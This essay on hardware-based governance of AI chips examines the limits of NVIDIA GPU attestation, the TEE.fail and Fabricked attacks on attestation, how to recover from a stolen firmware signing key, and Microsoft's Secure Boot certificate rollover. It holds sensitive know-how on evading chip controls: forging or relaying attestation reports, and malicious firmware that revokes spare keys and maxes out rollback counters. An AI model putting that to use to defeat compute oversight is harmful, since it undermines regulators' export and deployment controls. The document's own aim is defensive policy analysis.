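An attestation report contains hashes, and somebody has to decide which are acceptable. NVIDIA's checking software first verifies the GPU's certificates, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Then, according to Gu and colleagues, it compares the report's measurements, which can fill 64 records, with NVIDIA's lists of expected values.

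Because NVIDIA writes those lists, a harmful image that it released by mistake or under an order would pass attestation. NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic, but the check relies on NVIDIA rather than on the machine's operator.

Using another company's service may not help. Intel's service checks the host processor but relies on NVIDIA's service and expected values to check the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company both vouches for its network devices and supplies their expected values, though it also supports checking software written by others.

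A regulator that keeps its own list of reviewed releases would also need its own checking software. It could get the expected values for particular driver and firmware versions from NVIDIA's public service, which anyone can query, according to the IETF, an internet standards body. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*, an industry specification for lists of these values, allows companies other than the manufacturer to issue them.

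However, copying NVIDIA's values does not connect them to source code. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU. The reply said the measurements cover the GPU's firmware and fuses but gave no method for reproducing them. It added that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver on the host, so attestation could miss a mistake like releasing the driver that removed the mining limit.

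Failed checks can also have innocent causes. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently turning off a faulty memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a healthy GPU can fail the check. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 have had this repair and use an old driver, while 20 others have harmful firmware. Only about 2% of the failures would then come from harmful firmware, and investigators might stop taking failures seriously. Updating the drivers before the check would prevent these false alarms.

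### What TEE.fail found

Attestation also depends on secret keys inside the hardware. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, described an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor that confidential computing relies on. The attack observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory, with equipment that used second-hand parts and cost under $1,000. Similar attacks shortly before had worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

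The processors encrypt their memory in a way that lets an observer recognise repeated data. The researchers used this to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's system rated as trusted. They could then forge Intel attestation reports for any machine. They also recovered signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

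The researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. Programs then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection. They did not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

A verifier that accepts a report from any genuine GPU could therefore be fooled. A regulator that knows the identity of every licensed GPU and demands a report from each would be harder to fool, because one GPU's report would not count for another. NVIDIA collects the IP address and identity of GPUs that use its attestation service, so it might also notice if the same GPU appeared to report from two countries.

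#### The vendors' replies

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that was also out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct its memory encryption with a microcode update.

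NVIDIA's position is less clear. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur counts devices that spy on memory traffic among the "basic physical attacks" that confidential computing should withstand, but excludes "sophisticated" attacks. It was published before TEE.fail and does not discuss it. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers privately told NVIDIA about the attack in June 2025, and that NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement.

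Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when the customer trusts the cloud company's guards and technicians. It is much less reasonable for a deployment policy, because an owner who wants to evade the policy also controls the building. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Chuang and colleagues mention two defences: confirming that a machine is in a secure place, or accepting only listed processors known to be in one. The first would be circular for a location policy that relied on attestation to show where the machine was. The second is more promising because it would prevent someone from using a key from one processor to impersonate all the others.

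In 2026, other researchers showed that physical access is not always necessary. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud operator forge attestation reports from AMD server processors by exploiting flaws in how they start up. A regulator should therefore not rely only on evidence from the host processor to establish that a GPU is running approved firmware.

### Recovering from a lost key

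The repair depends on whether someone may have copied the key. If someone only used the signing service to sign one bad release, the manufacturer can raise the rollback counter above that release's version and keep the key. If someone may have a copy of the key, the manufacturer also has to revoke it, which requires the whole procedure.

1. Stop signing. The manufacturer suspends access to the signing service but preserves the HSM and its records. This stops an intruder or a dishonest employee, but not a thief who already has a copy of the key.
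2. Establish what the key has signed. Investigators compare the HSM's signature count with approved requests, published releases and any suspicious images. If the key has left the HSM, they cannot make a complete list and should assume that the thief can sign anything.
3. Move to a spare key. Staff take it out of offline storage, sign a clean release and test that release on every chip model. They do this before revoking the old key, because a chip with no usable key cannot start.
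4. Revoke the old key. Each chip installs the clean release, restarts with the spare key, and burns a fuse that permanently marks the old key as revoked.
5. Raise the rollback counter. This blocks flawed releases signed with keys that remain valid, including any early release signed with the spare key that turns out to be faulty.
6. Check the fleet. The manufacturer or regulator asks every chip for a fresh attestation report and compares it with a separate list. The report should also cover the revoked key and the counter. Any chip that does not answer counts as exposed.
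7. Replace what an update cannot repair, such as chips without a spare key and chips whose modified firmware ignores updates.

The manufacturer can also revoke the identity certificate of a missing GPU, so that the GPU fails attestation. It will keep computing, however.

The last step could take years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Until then, a chip that nobody can repair or recover may still be valuable to a smuggler.

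#### Spare key slots

A key slot holds one of the public keys that the chip accepts, and has a fuse to revoke that key. A chip with four slots can survive the theft of three keys, as long as no thief gets all four at once.

Some chips have a single fused hash that identifies one root key. If a thief copies that key, the manufacturer can either leave it in place, which lets the thief's images run, or revoke it (if the design allows), which stops the chip from starting. MSI faced this problem with the upper Boot Guard keys stolen in 2023.

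#### When the thief changes the fuses first

A thief may also be able to block recovery. On a chip whose firmware can burn fuses, a malicious image could revoke the spare keys, leaving the stolen key as the only one that works. An owner who wanted to permanently remove a restriction would have reason to install such an image.

The same image could raise the rollback counter. Suppose the counter's highest value is 64 and the manufacturer's latest release is version 6. If a thief's image sets the counter to 64, the chip will refuse version 6. Under Caliptra's rule, which accepts a version equal to the counter, the manufacturer can number a repair 64 and sign it with a spare key. But the counter can't go any higher, so it can never block a later release that turns out to be faulty. Under a rule that requires a version greater than the counter, the chip would refuse every future release.

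To prevent this, the chip should burn these fuses only on a command signed with a separate offline key, and ROM or fixed circuits should check that command. Software that someone with the ordinary firmware key can replace should not be able to burn the fuses.

### How much of a fleet stays exposed

Suppose a thief has copied the signing key for a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, and owners install the clean release on 90% of them within 30 days. This is a hypothetical case, but even such a fast response would leave many chips that accept the stolen key:

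> 100,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 10,000 GPUs

If 90% of the remaining chips were updated every 30 days, 1,000 would be left after 60 days and 100 after 90. In practice, progress would probably slow, because the last chips would include some in forgotten machines and some in machines whose owners cannot interrupt their work or do not want the update.

Ten thousand GPUs are enough to matter. If each performs 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed in training, a single cluster of them could do a great deal of work in 90 days:

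> 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The exposed GPUs would more likely be in many places, but a smuggler could try to collect them.

#### What expiring licences can do

Offline licensing would put pressure on owners who are slow to update. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 exposed GPUs run legitimate but outdated firmware, and the other 1,000 run an image without the licence check. Licences last 60 days, no owner has stockpiled any, and from the first day the regulator renews them only for chips with the clean release.

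By day 60, every old licence has expired. The 9,000 GPUs whose firmware still checks for a licence have either been updated or have stopped working. The other 1,000 keep running because their firmware no longer contains the check. Shorter licences would make the honest owners update sooner but would have no effect on these 1,000.

A GPU that halts on day 60 still accepts firmware signed with the stolen key, so its owner could install the modified image instead of the clean release. The regulator therefore needs to find out what happened to every chip that stopped requesting licences, which may require a site visit.

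### Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 certificates

Replacing a key on schedule should be easier than recovering from a theft, because the company has years to prepare and no thief is using the old key. Microsoft's recent experience suggests that even this can be hard. Most Windows PCs have used its 2011 certificates for UEFI Secure Boot. Notebookcheck reports that the three certificates expire between June and October 2026. Their replacements date from 2023.

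One of the expiring certificates was for Microsoft's Key Enrollment Key, which the company's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* places directly below the hardware maker's Platform Key. Microsoft therefore needed hardware makers to authorise the replacement.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* said that most devices would receive the new certificates automatically but some might also need a firmware update. A month before the first expiry date, Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot certificates start expiring June 24* reported that there was no fix for some older PCs and that machines running unsupported versions of Windows 10 would be harder to update. On 29 June, after that date had passed, Microsoft published guidance for people who still could not update.

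A PC that missed the deadline still started, so its owner might notice nothing, but it could no longer receive some new protections. Eclypsium explains that once the old Key Enrollment Key expires, Microsoft can no longer use it to add harmful software to the PC's blocklist. Preventing every outdated PC from starting would have been a stronger incentive to update, but would also have disabled machines for which no update existed.

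A theft would also require a separate revocation, because adding the 2023 certificates does not by itself make a PC reject software signed under the 2011 ones. Revocations can fail to reach machines too. In July 2024, Microsoft blocked some software that could bypass Secure Boot, but Matrosov and Pagani found that the change was missing for about six months from the industry's shared list, which machines outside Microsoft's update system relied on.

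A GPU maker would have some advantages over Microsoft. It signs the firmware itself, makes far fewer models, and sells mostly to data centres with professional staff. But it would not have three years to prepare after a theft. Some of its customers might also want to keep the old key working, whereas PC owners had little reason to resist Microsoft's update.
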